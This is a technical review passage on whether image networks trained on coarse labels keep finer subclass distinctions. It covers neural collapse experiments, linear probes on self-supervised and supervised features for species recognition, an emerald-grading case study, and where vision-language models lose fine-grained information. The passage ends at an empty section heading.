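Many proofs of neural collapse treat each image's features as free variables. These proofs ignore the content of the images, so they cannot show what happens to subclasses. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested what happens to subclasses by merging CIFAR-10's ten classes into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They paired the classes by index number, without regard to meaning.

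They trained ResNet-18 on the five labels for about 350 epochs, or passes through the training set, continuing well after the network stopped making training errors. NC1, computed on the five labels, fell towards zero and the five averages approached equal spacing, so by the usual measures the network had collapsed.

Yang and colleagues then computed the average squared distance between the features of every two original classes. Images from the same original class stayed closer together than images from the two classes in a merged pair. Under complete collapse, an airplane would be as close to a dog as to another airplane. Images from the same original class had also drawn together earlier in training, before the merged labels had their full effect. Two-dimensional plots of each merged pair showed two distinct clusters.

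To measure how much of the original labelling the features preserved, they reduced the features within each pair to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then split the result into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. Using the clusters as labels, they trained a linear probe on the unreduced features and scored it on CIFAR-10's ordinary ten-class test set.

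The probe scored over 93%, close to the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start. A probe trained on the true ten labels did about as well. Knowing only which pair an image belonged to would have given 50%. Yang and colleagues had to supply the number of classes in each pair and use the test labels to match the anonymous clusters to class names.

t-SNE can produce clusters that do not correspond to anything in the data, but a probe trained on such clusters would not have matched the true classes on held-out images. The result therefore rules out all the ways in which the distinction could have been missing or hard to read. The features contained it, a linear probe could read it, and finding it took no fine-grained training labels.

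Even after 1,000 epochs of training, the distances still showed the ten original classes, and a plot of the airplane-and-dog pair still showed two groups. Yang and colleagues reported no probe score for this run, so probe accuracy may have declined somewhat.

The results also depended on the network. DenseNet-121 behaved like ResNet-18, but in VGG-18, an older design, the distance between the two halves of a pair shrank at almost the same time as the distances within each original class, and to nearly the same level. Yang and colleagues did not determine why.

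They concluded that VGG-18 could not distinguish the classes within a pair, but average distances can hide a distinction that a linear probe would detect. Suppose the features have independent noise of standard deviation 1 in 512 dimensions, and the averages of two subclasses are 6 apart. The average squared distance between two images is 2 × 512 = 1,024 within a subclass and 1,024 + 36 = 1,060 across subclasses. That 3.5% difference would be hard to see on a colour map, but the best linear probe would be right 99.9% of the time. A probe on VGG-18's features would show whether they lack the distinction or contain it at a small scale.

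### Superclasses whose members look alike

Real superclasses are seldom as mixed as "airplane or dog". CIFAR-100, a related dataset, groups its 100 classes into 20 official superclasses of five classes each, such as aquatic mammals and large carnivores. When Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on these 20 labels, only some of the subclasses separated. In one vehicle group, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, while buses, pickup trucks and trains were separate from them. Among the invertebrates, crabs and lobsters overlapped, and the other three classes were more distinct. When the researchers grouped the same 100 classes at random into 20 superclasses, the subclasses separated much better.

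This comparison relies on two-dimensional plots. Two classes that overlap in such a plot may still be separable in the full feature space, and Yang and colleagues did not report a probe score for the official superclasses. Their simulation with artificial data does support the general pattern. They trained a small network on clusters of points under merged labels and varied the distance between clusters that shared a label. These clusters stayed separate in the network's features only if they were far enough apart in the original data.

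The arbitrary pairs were the easier test because no single visual feature is common to airplanes and dogs and absent from the other eight classes. To give both the same label, the network has to detect airplanes, detect dogs and combine the results. It therefore has to learn the distinction that the probe is later used to detect, and the experiment shows that the last layer does not erase it. In contrast, a network can assign a label that covers bicycles and motorcycles by detecting two wheels and handlebars, so it may never develop features that tell them apart. The paired classes were also very different from each other, so the experiment provides little evidence about similar classes, such as two species of gull.

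Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, found indirect support for this explanation. They call a broad task high in "boundary redundancy" if a network can solve it without drawing the boundaries between subclasses. Separating cats and dogs from cars and trucks has high redundancy, while separating cats and trucks from dogs and cars has low redundancy because almost every boundary between the four classes matters. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on either the broad labels or the four narrow ones, then tested both groups on the broad task. Training on narrow labels never helped when redundancy was high and consistently helped when it was low.

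Those scores measure accuracy on broad labels, so they show what each task requires but not what a subclass probe would find. The authors also could not find a general formula for boundary redundancy, so they used the accuracy of logistic regression on the broad task as a proxy. The narrow labels helped less when this linear classifier was more accurate.

### Why detectors of common features grow faster

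*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network trained on broad labels can end up barely responding to subclass features. The paper's model has two superclasses, each with k subclasses, and treats an image as a collection of patches. Some patches contain a feature common to the whole superclass, such as the shape of a cat's ears. About as many contain a feature found only in one subclass, such as the fur of a Persian cat, and the rest are noise. All features are equally strong and at right angles to each other.

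The network has one layer of units that compare their weights with every patch and respond when the match exceeds a threshold. Training on the two broad labels then proceeds as follows:

1. The weights start out random, and a few units happen to respond to each feature. These groups of detectors are about equally strong for common and subclass features.
2. Each training step moves a detector's weights towards the patches that activate it. Every image in the superclass contains the common feature, but only about one in k contains the feature of a given subclass. The common detectors therefore grow about k times as fast.
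3. The gap persists, so after enough steps the response to a common feature is about k times the response to a subclass feature.
4. The common features are enough to classify the training images with confidence, and the training signal then fades. The common response levels off at around log d, where d is the number of dimensions in a patch. The subclass response gets no further than about log(d)/k, which approaches zero in the theorem's limit of large d and many subclasses.

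The network classifies ordinary images almost perfectly but often fails on images that lack the common feature, such as a close-up of fur. Longer training does not fix this within the theorem's very generous limits. With subclass labels, the outcome changes at step 2. Every image labelled "Persian cat" contains both the common feature and the Persian feature, so detectors for both grow at about the same rate.

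The theorem seems to contradict both the 93% from the merged pairs and a theorem by Yang and colleagues. They considered a network with one hidden layer, trained on four clusters of points with centres at right angles and two clusters to each label. After training, the features of two points from the same cluster are much closer together than those of two points from different clusters with the same label. The assumptions behind the two sets of results differ in several ways.

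| | Hong and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Feature common to the superclass | Present in every training image | None in the theorem, none by design in the merged pairs |
| Subclasses per label | Many, growing with the dimension d | Two |
| Length of training in the theorem | Any number of steps up to a polynomial in d | A limited number of steps |
| Outcome | Superclass accuracy on images without the common feature | Distances between features, and a subclass probe on ResNet-18 |

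The common feature matters most. Without it, step 2 gives no detector an advantage, and the network can reduce its training loss only by responding to the subclasses. The number of subclasses also matters, because a factor of two at step 3 would leave a substantial subclass response.

Hong and colleagues did not test a subclass probe, and their experiments on real photographs measured only accuracy on the target labels after further training. Their theorem doesn't rule out a successful subclass probe. It limits the size of the subclass response, but a probe can make up for a small response with a large weight as long as the noise is even smaller. A large weight doesn't help if the response drops below a unit's threshold, because the unit's output is then exactly zero.

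Besides weakening some features, broad labels may change how features are organised. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet photographs with only 2 to 64 labels. To create the labels, they found the directions of greatest variation in the features of an already trained network and split the images at the median along each one. Three splits give eight classes, each with well over 100,000 images.

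Networks trained on as few as eight of these classes had features that resembled activity in higher visual areas of human and macaque brains at least as closely as those of a 1,000-class network. They also agreed better with human judgments of which objects look alike. Mehta and Bonner checked whether coarse training produces a reduced version of the 1,000-class features. They cut both sets of features down to their main directions of variation, and the two sets still differed in how well they matched brain activity. This suggests that a coarse-trained network arranges images differently, and that a researcher cannot predict its features by removing detail from those of a fine-trained network. But the comparison depends on the overall pattern of similarities between images, so a network could do well on it and still confuse two species of gull.

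### Recovering subclasses with Grafit

Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2020), in *Grafit*, measured how much fine-grained detail is lost when a network is trained on natural superclasses, and proposed a remedy. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses and, separately, on 127 broad labels for ImageNet. They then tested the features on the original 100 and 1,000 classes with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which requires no further training of the network and labels an image by a weighted vote among the training images with the most similar features.

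Grafit replaces the usual training loss with the sum of two others. The neighbour loss picks a random neighbour j for each image i with probability

p_ij ∝ exp(cos(g_i, g_j)/σ),

where g_i and g_j are the feature vectors, cos measures how closely their directions agree, and σ controls how strongly the choice favours the closest images. The loss is −log of the total probability that the neighbour has the same broad label. The instance loss rewards the network for giving similar features to differently cropped and altered copies of the same photograph. It uses no labels, and it is borrowed from self-supervised learning, in which networks train on unlabelled images. The idea is that recognising an individual photograph takes details that the broad label ignores.

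| Test on the fine classes | Usual training, broad labels | Grafit, broad labels | Usual training, fine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours | 71.8% | 77.7% | 82.7% |
| ImageNet, nearest neighbours | 54.7% | 69.1% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuned linear classifier | 82.3% | 83.7% | 82.7% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned linear classifier | 78.1% | 77.9% | 79.3% |

On the nearest-neighbour test, training on broad labels lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 23 on ImageNet, and Grafit recovered more than half of each drop. Most of the gain came from combining labels with the instance loss. On ImageNet, adding the instance loss to the usual loss raised accuracy from 54.7% to 65.0%. The neighbour loss alone gave 55.4%, and the instance loss alone gave 41.7%.

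The last two rows of the table, unlike the nearest-neighbour scores, seem to show almost no loss from broad labels. Touvron and colleagues describe the test behind these rows as fine-tuning a linear classifier on top of the features. If the network's weights stayed fixed, the subclasses were linearly decodable all along, and the nearest-neighbour test missed them because it gives little weight to small features. But two other results in their appendix raise doubts that the weights stayed fixed in every such test. A ResNet-18 trained without labels reached 76.5% on CIFAR-100's 100 classes after fine-tuning. In another experiment, they split each of the 20 superclasses into two random halves and fitted a linear classifier to the resulting 40 labels. On features trained without labels, the classifier got only 26.4% of its own training images right, although knowing the superclass alone would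 have given 50%. Features that separate 20 superclasses so poorly would be unlikely to support 76.5% on 100 classes, so the nearest-neighbour scores are the safer evidence about frozen features.

Touvron and colleagues also varied the breadth of the labels on iNaturalist 2018, which contains photographs of 8,142 species. They trained each Grafit network on labels from a single level of the biological classification, then tested how well it could classify species using nearest neighbours.

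| Training labels | Number of labels | Average species per label | Accuracy on species |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15.9% |
| Kingdom | 6 | 1,357 | 20.4% |
| Order | 272 | 30 | 42.7% |
| Family | 1,118 | 7.3 | 51.2% |
| Genus | 4,401 | 1.9 | 61.9% |
| Species | 8,142 | 1 | 67.7% |

Accuracy falls steadily as each label covers more species, which is consistent with Hong and colleagues' argument. Training with labels for the six kingdoms raises accuracy by less than five points over training without labels. A genus in this collection contains about two species on average, like the pairs in the merged CIFAR-10, but its species usually look much more alike than an airplane and a dog. Training on genus labels still lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, even with a method designed to preserve such distinctions.

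## Species recognition from frozen image features

Many image networks train on photographs without labels. A probe on their features shows which distinctions they learn this way. In 2021, species were among the distinctions they learned worst. Linear probes on label-free features trailed networks trained with labels by about 4 percentage points on scenes and 30 on species. By 2025, probes on the best label-free features had overtaken those 2021 networks on the same 10,000 species, and much of the gain came from better-chosen training photographs.

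### SimCLR on scenes, objects and species

SimCLR learns from unlabelled photographs by making two altered copies of each one, randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured. Its contrastive loss trains the network to give the two copies similar features and to give copies of different photographs dissimilar ones.

In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 with SimCLR on a million photographs from each of several collections, then fitted linear probes to the frozen features. One collection was iNat21, which Van Horn, Cole and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections*. It contains 2.7 million training photographs of 10,000 species from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post and identify wildlife.

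| Collection | Classes | Linear probe on SimCLR features | Network trained on the labels | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 (scenes) | 365 | 50.1% | 53.9% | 3.8 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 1,000 | 64.4% | 74.1% | 9.7 |
| iNat21 (species) | 10,000 | 49.3% | 79.1% | 29.8 |

The two columns of scores differ in more than the features, because training on the labels adjusted every layer of the network, while the probe only weighted existing features. Cole and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the frozen features of the label-trained networks. These probes scored 76.9% on iNat21 and 71.1% on ImageNet, compared with 50.6% and 64.7% for probes on SimCLR features trained on the full collections. The species gap is still 26 points when both use linear probes, so most of the original gap comes from the features.

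The experiment does not settle whether the SimCLR features lack the species distinctions or encode them nonlinearly, because nobody trained a nonlinear probe on them. A shortage of labels is a less likely cause of the probe's poor performance, since it had about 270 labelled photographs per species. With only 50,000 labelled photographs, or about five per species, the probe did far worse, scoring about 58 points below the label-trained network. The same number of labels left a gap of 23 points on ImageNet (about 50 photographs per class) and 11 points on Places365 (about 137 per class).

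### Accuracy along the label tree

Cole and colleagues also scored the iNat21 classifiers at each level of the biological classification, from 3 kingdoms to 10,000 species. The SimCLR probe and the label-trained network were about equally accurate on kingdoms. Both became less accurate at finer levels, but the probe's accuracy fell much faster. The gap also widened at finer levels on ImageNet and Places365, but by less. Two other label-free methods, MoCo and BYOL, showed the same steep fall on iNat21. BYOL was the most accurate of the three, but it was still 20 points behind the label-trained network on species.

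For these curves, the researchers trained each classifier only once, on species labels, and then replaced every predicted and true species with the group it belongs to. If the classifier mistakes a herring gull for a ring-billed gull, it is wrong at the species level but right at the genus level. Accuracy scored this way can never fall as the labels become coarser, so the slope of a single curve is partly a result of the scoring method. Comparing the curves is more informative. When either classifier gets the species wrong, it usually still picks one from the right kingdom. At finer levels, the SimCLR probe's mistakes fall outside the right group much more often than the other classifier's.

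A probe trained directly on families could score higher or lower than these curves suggest. It would have more examples per label and would not need to separate species. But it would have only one weight vector for each family, while the species probe has one for each species. The species probe can therefore recognise a family whose members lie in several separate regions of feature space, even if no single direction distinguishes them all.

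The gap on kingdoms also can't be large if both classifiers are almost always right. That cannot explain the differences between the collections, because the gap is smallest on Places365, where both scores are near 50%. The number of classes is harder to rule out as an explanation, since it rises with granularity from one collection to the next.

### Overall similarity or bad crops

Cole and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss groups images by overall visual similarity. A network can usually match two copies of one photograph using the background, the pose and the general shape of the animal, so it seldom needs subtle details such as the wing pattern that separates two gull species. The resulting groups in feature space would not correspond to species, and a test on broad categories would not reveal the problem.

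They considered the simpler explanation that SimCLR's random recolouring destroys colour cues that identify species. But on ImageNet, the dataset for which researchers had tuned the recolouring, accuracy also fell faster with SimCLR than with supervised training. The recolouring therefore seems unlikely to be the whole cause.

If the hypothesis is right, a network should learn finer details from photographs that resemble one another, because it can't tell them apart by general appearance. Two results fit this prediction. Training on 100,000 ImageNet photographs from 200 classes instead of 1,000 raised accuracy on iNat21 from 29.0% to 31.4%, but lowered accuracy on Places365 from 42.9% to 39.0%. In the second experiment, SimCLR trained on 250,000 species photographs scored 45.1% on iNat21, and adding 750,000 photographs of objects, scenes and land seen from above lowered the score to 41.0%.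 Cole and colleagues call the first experiment preliminary, and neither experiment directly measures what the features group together.

Van Horn and colleagues point to how small the animals are in the photographs. In an earlier iNaturalist collection, half of the birds filled less than 7% of the photograph, while half of the birds in ImageNet filled at least 40%. SimCLR's crops can be as small as 8% of the image, so one or both crops of an iNaturalist photograph may contain no bird. Matching them would then teach the network to recognise the habitat. This could remove the same species detail, but better cropping would fix it without replacing the contrastive loss.

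### NeWT: two classes at a time

Van Horn and colleagues also built NeWT (Natural World Tasks), a set of 164 tasks that domain experts helped to check. Every task has two classes, so the number of classes is no longer a complication. In 102 of the tasks, the goal is to tell two similar species apart. Others involve identifying whether a shorebird hatched this year, whether a plant is diseased or whether two lizards are mating. Each task has about 50 to 100 images per class for training and as many for testing, and chance accuracy is 50%.

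The classifier was a linear SVM on the features of ResNet-50's last block. The researchers chose its penalty for each task by three-fold cross-validation, which fits the SVM with each candidate penalty on two thirds of the training images and tests it on the remaining third, rotating through the thirds. Each task had at most about 200 training images, so these scores depend on how easily a probe can find a distinction as well as on whether the features contain it. The table compares three ways of training the ResNet-50.

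| Task group (number of tasks) | ImageNet labels | iNat21 species labels | SimCLR on iNat21, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species pairs (102) | 72.5% | 81.4% | 66.1% |
| Age (14) | 79.3% | 89.4% | 68.8% |
| Other attributes (7) | 84.6% | 87.2% | 72.3% |
| Health (9) | 84.1% | 85.4% | 82.3% |
| Behaviour (16) | 71.5% | 76.1% | 67.4% |
| Context (8) | 81.3% | 76.4% | 82.2% |
| Counting (2) | 59.5% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
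| Photograph as a whole (6) | 85.9% | 85.3% | 90.0% |
| All tasks (164) | 74.4% | 80.6% | 68.9% |

Counting was the hardest group for all three sets of features, though it has only two tasks. Species pairs were the next hardest for SimCLR features, which scored 0.32 on them after correction for chance, compared with 0.63 for features trained on species labels. The weakness of SimCLR features on species therefore persists when every task has two classes. For the ImageNet-trained features, behaviour was the next hardest, with species pairs close behind. For the species-trained features, behaviour and context were about equally hard.

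SimCLR features had their clearest advantage on tasks about the whole photograph, such as judging whether its quality is high or low. They also did slightly better than the other features on context tasks, such as telling whether a hummingbird is feeding at a flower. Both results fit the idea that SimCLR captures overall appearance, as well as the explanation based on crops that miss the animal.

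The age tasks are another example of incomplete neural collapse. As with the merged CIFAR-10 pairs, a linear probe could still decode a distinction finer than the training labels. The species labels contain no information about age, yet training on them raised accuracy on the age tasks to 89.4%, ten points higher than with ImageNet-trained features.

Training on fine-grained labels helped mainly with subjects close to those the labels covered. On CUB, a set of 200 bird species, linear probes scored 86.4% on features trained with iNat21 labels and 65.0% on features trained with ImageNet labels. On a collection of car models, the iNat21 features scored only 17.7%, while the ImageNet features scored 47.9%. Features that distinguish bird species well can therefore distinguish car models very poorly, so a probe's success on one task is weak evidence about the other.

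### How label-free features caught up

Progress after 2021 came from much larger networks, trained on far more photographs with different losses. *DINOv2* (2023) trained a network without labels or captions and compared it with OpenCLIP, which was trained to match photographs with their captions. In linear-probe tests, DINOv2 scored 9.7 points higher than OpenCLIP on iNat21 and 2.3 points lower on Places205, a collection of scenes. DINOv2 was therefore better on the finer distinctions and worse on the coarser ones, the reverse of SimCLR's pattern in 2021.

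Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, compared newer networks with linear probes on frozen features:

| Features | Training | Places205 (scenes) | iNat21 (species) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Curated photographs, no labels | 70.0% | 89.8% |
| DINOv2 | Curated photographs, no labels | 68.2% | 86.1% |
| Web-DINO | Uncurated photographs, no labels | 69.6% | 74.1% |
| PEcore | Photographs with captions | 71.3% | 87.0% |
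| SigLIP 2 | Photographs with captions | 70.5% | 82.7% |

DINOv3's 89.8% is 40 points above the SimCLR probe of 2021 and almost 11 above the label-trained ResNet-50. It also exceeds the 88.4% that a linear probe on the same features scored on ImageNet, which has a tenth as many classes. Measured against the ResNet-50, the 2021 gap has closed, but the comparison does not include a network of DINOv3's size trained on species labels, which might score higher.

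Web-DINO has 7 billion parameters and DINOv2 has 1.1 billion. Web-DINO was slightly better on scenes but 12 points worse on species, so size alone did not close the gap in species recognition.

The choice of training images made a large difference. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion public Instagram images. One selection method grouped the images by similarity and sampled evenly across the groups, so that common subjects did not vastly outnumber rare ones. Another retrieved images similar to those in chosen reference datasets. They trained a network on each version of the data for the same 200,000 steps.

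| Training data | ImageNet, linear probe | iNat21 |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected images | 84.8% | 70.1% |
| Sampled evenly across groups | 85.4% | 81.3% |
| Retrieved by similarity | 86.7% | 86.0% |
| Final mixture | 87.2% | 87.0% |

Selecting the training data added 17 points on species recognition but 2.4 on ImageNet. A researcher who chose training data by its effect on ImageNet would have seen little benefit from selection. The network was trained without labels, but people still influenced what it learned by picking reference datasets partly to cover subjects needed for later tests.

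These results show that training without labels need not favour coarse distinctions. They don't refute the hypothesis about contrastive losses, because DINOv3 uses a different objective. It trains the network to reproduce the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself, both for whole images and for hidden patches. The patch objective may reward local detail that SimCLR's objective does not require, but the data comparison above cannot test this because it kept the objective the same.

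Label errors may leave little room for improvement on iNat21. In a small check, an expert agreed with the iNaturalist community's species labels about 85% of the time, and Van Horn and colleagues could not say whether the labels' true accuracy was closer to 85% or 95%. Label errors matter more as features improve. When experts corrected the labels in CUB, accuracy with the species-trained features rose from 86.4% to 89.1%, while accuracy with features from SimCLR trained on iNat21 rose only from 36.5% to 37.1%.

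### Species labels on a large scale

Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *BioCLIP 2*, instead used far more labels. They started from CLIP, a network trained on captioned photographs, and trained it further on 214 million images of organisms from about 952,000 taxonomic groups. The network learned to match each image with the organism's scientific name, common name and place in the biological classification.

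On NeWT, classifiers on BioCLIP 2's frozen features reached 89.1%. DINOv2 scored 83.7% and the original CLIP 83.4% in the same comparison, and the best ResNet-50 of 2021 had scored 80.6%. The first BioCLIP, a smaller network trained on a smaller labelled collection, scored 82.7%, below DINOv2 and CLIP despite its species labels. As Gu and colleagues increased the training data from 1 million to 214 million images, performance improved steadily on NeWT and on four other tests that did not require matching species names. A larger network also helped. They did not train on the full collection without its labels, so how much the labels contributed on their own is unknown.

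The advantage was larger when labelled examples were scarce. With five labelled images per class, BioCLIP 2 averaged 78.3% over ten species and plant-disease tasks, and DINOv2 averaged 61.2%. On one insect task, DINOv2 scored only 14.7%, compared with 89.3% for BioCLIP 2. DINOv2's features can still separate many insects when labels are plentiful. Insects make up a quarter of the species in iNat21, so a probe with 86.1% overall accuracy must classify at least 45% of the insect photographs correctly. The two tests use different photographs, and perhaps different sizes of DINOv2, but the contrast matches what the sample-size calculation predicts for a distinction that is present in the features but hard to find.

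BioCLIP 2 also preserved differences within a species. As the model's training data grew, a species classifier trained on juvenile birds became better at recognising adults, and a classifier separating juveniles from adults improved as well. Both improvements are possible if age and species vary along different directions in the features, since a classifier can then identify species regardless of age while age remains detectable.

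A theorem by Gu and colleagues explains why the training allows this. Let μ_k be the typical feature vector of species k, and let δ be the deviation of one image from the typical vector μ_s of its own species. When the typical vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, the loss constrains δ through

(1/2τ²) · [ Σ_k w_k (μ_k · δ)² − (μ_s · δ)² ],

where τ is a fixed constant and w_k measures how strongly species k competes with s. The deviation appears only in its products with the species vectors. If δ is at right angles to all of them, every product is zero and the deviation costs nothing, however large it is. A linear probe can then read age along δ without interference from species. The theorem shows only that the loss tolerates such differences. The evidence that they exist comes from measurements, which found that the share of within-species variation lying along the species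 directions shrank as the training data grew.

Specialising in species recognition can still make a network worse at other tasks. *BioBench* (2025) tested 46 frozen networks on ecological tasks. BioCLIP 2 scored higher than SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, on identifying fungi (51.0 against 38.6), but lower on MammalNet, a dataset of mammal behaviour (46.4 against 66.3). ImageNet accuracy predicted *BioBench* results poorly. When two leading networks were compared, the one with the higher ImageNet score did worse on *BioBench* roughly 30% of the time.

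### Reading a different part of the network

Some fine distinctions that seem to be missing from a network's features may be detectable by a linear probe placed a few operations away. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) trained linear probes on different parts of the last layer of a vision transformer (ViT) with 307 million parameters. Probes on the layer's final output, where researchers usually place them, reached 94.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 82.8% on CIFAR-100, but 49.6% on Aircraft, a set of 100 similar aircraft types. CIFAR-100 also has 100 classes, but Aircraft has far fewer training images per class.

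Inside the layer, a linear step produces a set of numbers, and a fixed nonlinear function then transforms each of them.

| Where the probe reads | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Aircraft | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output of the layer | 94.9% | 82.8% | 49.6% | 73.2% |
| Before the nonlinear function | 94.0% | 80.9% | 50.0% | 72.8% |
| After the nonlinear function | 95.7% | 84.9% | 54.2% | 80.5% |

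Applying the function raised accuracy by 4.2 points on Aircraft and 7.7 on Food-101, compared with 1.7 on CIFAR-10. Because the function cannot add information, the original features must have contained some fine distinctions that the linear probe could not use. The gains were modest, and about 46% of the aircraft images were still misclassified, so this kind of nonlinear encoding explains only a small part of the difficulty.

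### Grading emeralds with 37 photographs

Specialists often have far fewer labels than any of these tests provide. *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues, 2026) used 37 photographs of emeralds that a certified gemologist graded by internal flaws. Twenty-one had no flaws visible to the naked eye, nine had moderate flaws and seven had heavy ones.

The researchers compared four frozen ViTs of the same design, each with about 86 million parameters and 768 features. One was trained on ImageNet labels. The others were SigLIP 2, a small version of DINOv3, and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The researchers trained each probe on 36 stones, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every stone. Two of the probes were linear. The other two, XGBoost and random forest, combine many decision trees and can draw nonlinear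 boundaries. The scores are AUROC values for distinguishing each grade from the other two, averaged over the three grades.

| Features | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 0.768 | 0.739 | 0.604 | 0.713 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.735 | 0.697 | 0.706 | 0.596 |
| MAE | 0.636 | 0.551 | 0.713 | 0.603 |
| DINOv3 | 0.625 | 0.530 | 0.470 | 0.497 |
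| Random numbers | 0.474 | 0.434 | 0.689 | 0.403 |

Hackett and colleagues conclude that training on labels or captions makes the grades linearly readable, while MAE encodes them in a form that needs a nonlinear probe. But XGBoost scored 0.689 on random numbers unrelated to the stones (last row), so its 0.713 on MAE features is little evidence of a nonlinear encoding. The researchers also urge caution about the MAE result.

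With only seven heavily flawed stones and thirty others, the AUROC of a probe with no information varies by chance around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. The difference of 0.033 between the two best logistic scores is therefore far too small to rank those networks. The researchers also repeated each test 1,000 times with shuffled grades. For logistic regression on the label-trained features, only 0.3% of the shuffled runs did as well as the real one. This is good evidence that the features contain some information about the grades, but none of the other fifteen network-and-probe combinations would pass a standard correction for multiple tests, and this one passes narrowly.

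Logistic regression on the label-trained features ranked the stones better than chance, as measured by AUROC, but its accuracy was hardly better than that of calling every stone clean. It graded 22 of the 37 stones correctly, and that guess would have been right for 21.

The researchers edited dark deposits into the photographs of the 21 clean stones to check whether the probes responded to flaws or to some other property of the images. The logistic probe on SigLIP 2 features changed its grade for eight stones, the probe on label-trained features for four, the one on DINOv3 features for one and the one on MAE features for none. The edits left the outline, lighting and background unchanged, so the changed grades reflect the interior of the stone. The SigLIP 2 probe, the most responsive of the four, still graded 13 visibly flawed stones as clean.

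DINOv3 had the best features in the iNat21 comparison and the worst in the emerald study. The emerald study used a version with about one eightieth as many parameters, tested it on a subject far from wildlife, and trained the probe on 36 examples in total, compared with about 270 per species in iNat21. Any of these differences could explain the reversal. Of the four networks in the emerald study, only MAE and the label-trained network learned from the same dataset, ImageNet, so the training method alone may not explain the ranking.

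## What vision-language models encode and what they answer

The image networks above output only features, so researchers needed a probe to get a label from them. A vision-language model also answers questions about a photograph in words, so researchers can compare its answers with a probe's predictions from its features. The two often disagree on fine distinctions, which helps researchers locate where a distinction is lost.

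### From photograph to answer

Most open vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder, usually a ViT, divides the image into patches and produces one feature vector for each. A projector, often a small MLP, converts these vectors into inputs for the language model. The language model processes them and the words of the question as a single sequence. Its last layer outputs a vector for every position, and the vector at the final position determines the first word of the answer.

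A probe can read the features after any layer of the encoder, after the projector, or after any layer of the language model. The encoder produces many patch vectors per photograph, so researchers usually average them into one vector before probing, a step called pooling.

A failure on a fine distinction can then have three causes. If the features lack the distinction, no probe will find it there or at any later point. If the features contain it but the answer doesn't reflect it, a probe finds it even though the model answers incorrectly. If pooling removed it, a probe on the averaged features fails, but a probe that keeps parts of the image separate, or one on a later layer, can still succeed.

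### LLaVA-1.5 and the cost of projection

*Finer* (Kim and Ji, 2024) tested LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that connects a CLIP encoder to the language model Vicuna. The model was asked to identify the subjects of iNat21 photographs at three levels of detail. The 13-billion-parameter version was right 96.9% of the time on broad groups such as birds, 40.6% on narrower groups such as owls, and 1.6% on species. (The paper's introduction gives 98.4% and 46.9% for the first two levels.) OpenAI's stronger GPT-4V scored 100%, 83.1% and 18.8%.

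The decline is partly due to the question format. The prompt listed 11 options for broad groups, but for species the model had to produce the right name out of 10,000 without a list, and an answer counted only if the exact name appeared near its start. The sample may also have been small. A score of 1.56% is 1/64, and several other scores in the same table are almost exact multiples of that fraction.

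Two further tests suggest that the models could do better with the same photographs. GPT-4V's species score rose from 18.8% to 53.1% when Kim and Ji had it list the organism's visible attributes before naming the species, so its direct answers had left out information it could extract from the photographs. The same prompt did not help LLaVA-1.5. In the other test, Kim and Ji replaced the photograph with a written list of the species' attributes. LLaVA-1.5 named more species from the text than from the image, so its language model had some of the necessary knowledge. The comparison favours text, though, because the list contained attributes selected to identify the species.

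Kim and Ji also trained classifiers on the CLIP features before and after LLaVA-1.5's projector. Accuracy fell substantially after projection on all six image collections. They call this linear probing, but they describe the classifier as an MLP layer, so the accuracy may not measure linear decodability.

*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison as part of its benchmark, FG-BMK. It uses linear probes, following DINOv2's evaluation method. The last column of the table adds Kim and Ji's scores for the answers of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which had no training on these collections.

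| Collection | Probe before projector | Probe after projector | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (200 bird species) | 79.8% | 73.2% | 5.3% |
| Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) | 81.2% | 78.1% | 16.7% |
| Stanford Cars (196 models) | 87.6% | 83.9% | 25.3% |
| Food-101 (101 dishes) | 94.3% | 93.4% | – |
| DeepFashion (46 types of clothing) | 69.9% | 67.3% | – |

On birds, projection lowers probe accuracy by 6.6 points, and the model's answers are another 68 points less accurate than the probe on the projected features. The pattern is the same for dogs and cars. The projector therefore accounts for only a small part of the failure. The 68-point gap overstates the loss after projection, because the probe learned from labelled examples and chose among 200 classes, while the model had to produce a name without labelled examples or a list of classes.

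Yu and colleagues suspected that the projector had learned from captions that were too coarse, such as "a bird" for a photograph of one particular species. Retraining it on captions that named the fine category recovered about 1.5 of the 3.4 points lost on average across the five collections, and all of the loss on Food-101. The projector may have encoded some distinctions nonlinearly or more weakly, so the remaining loss does not necessarily mean that it deleted information.

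### Answers after training, and newer models

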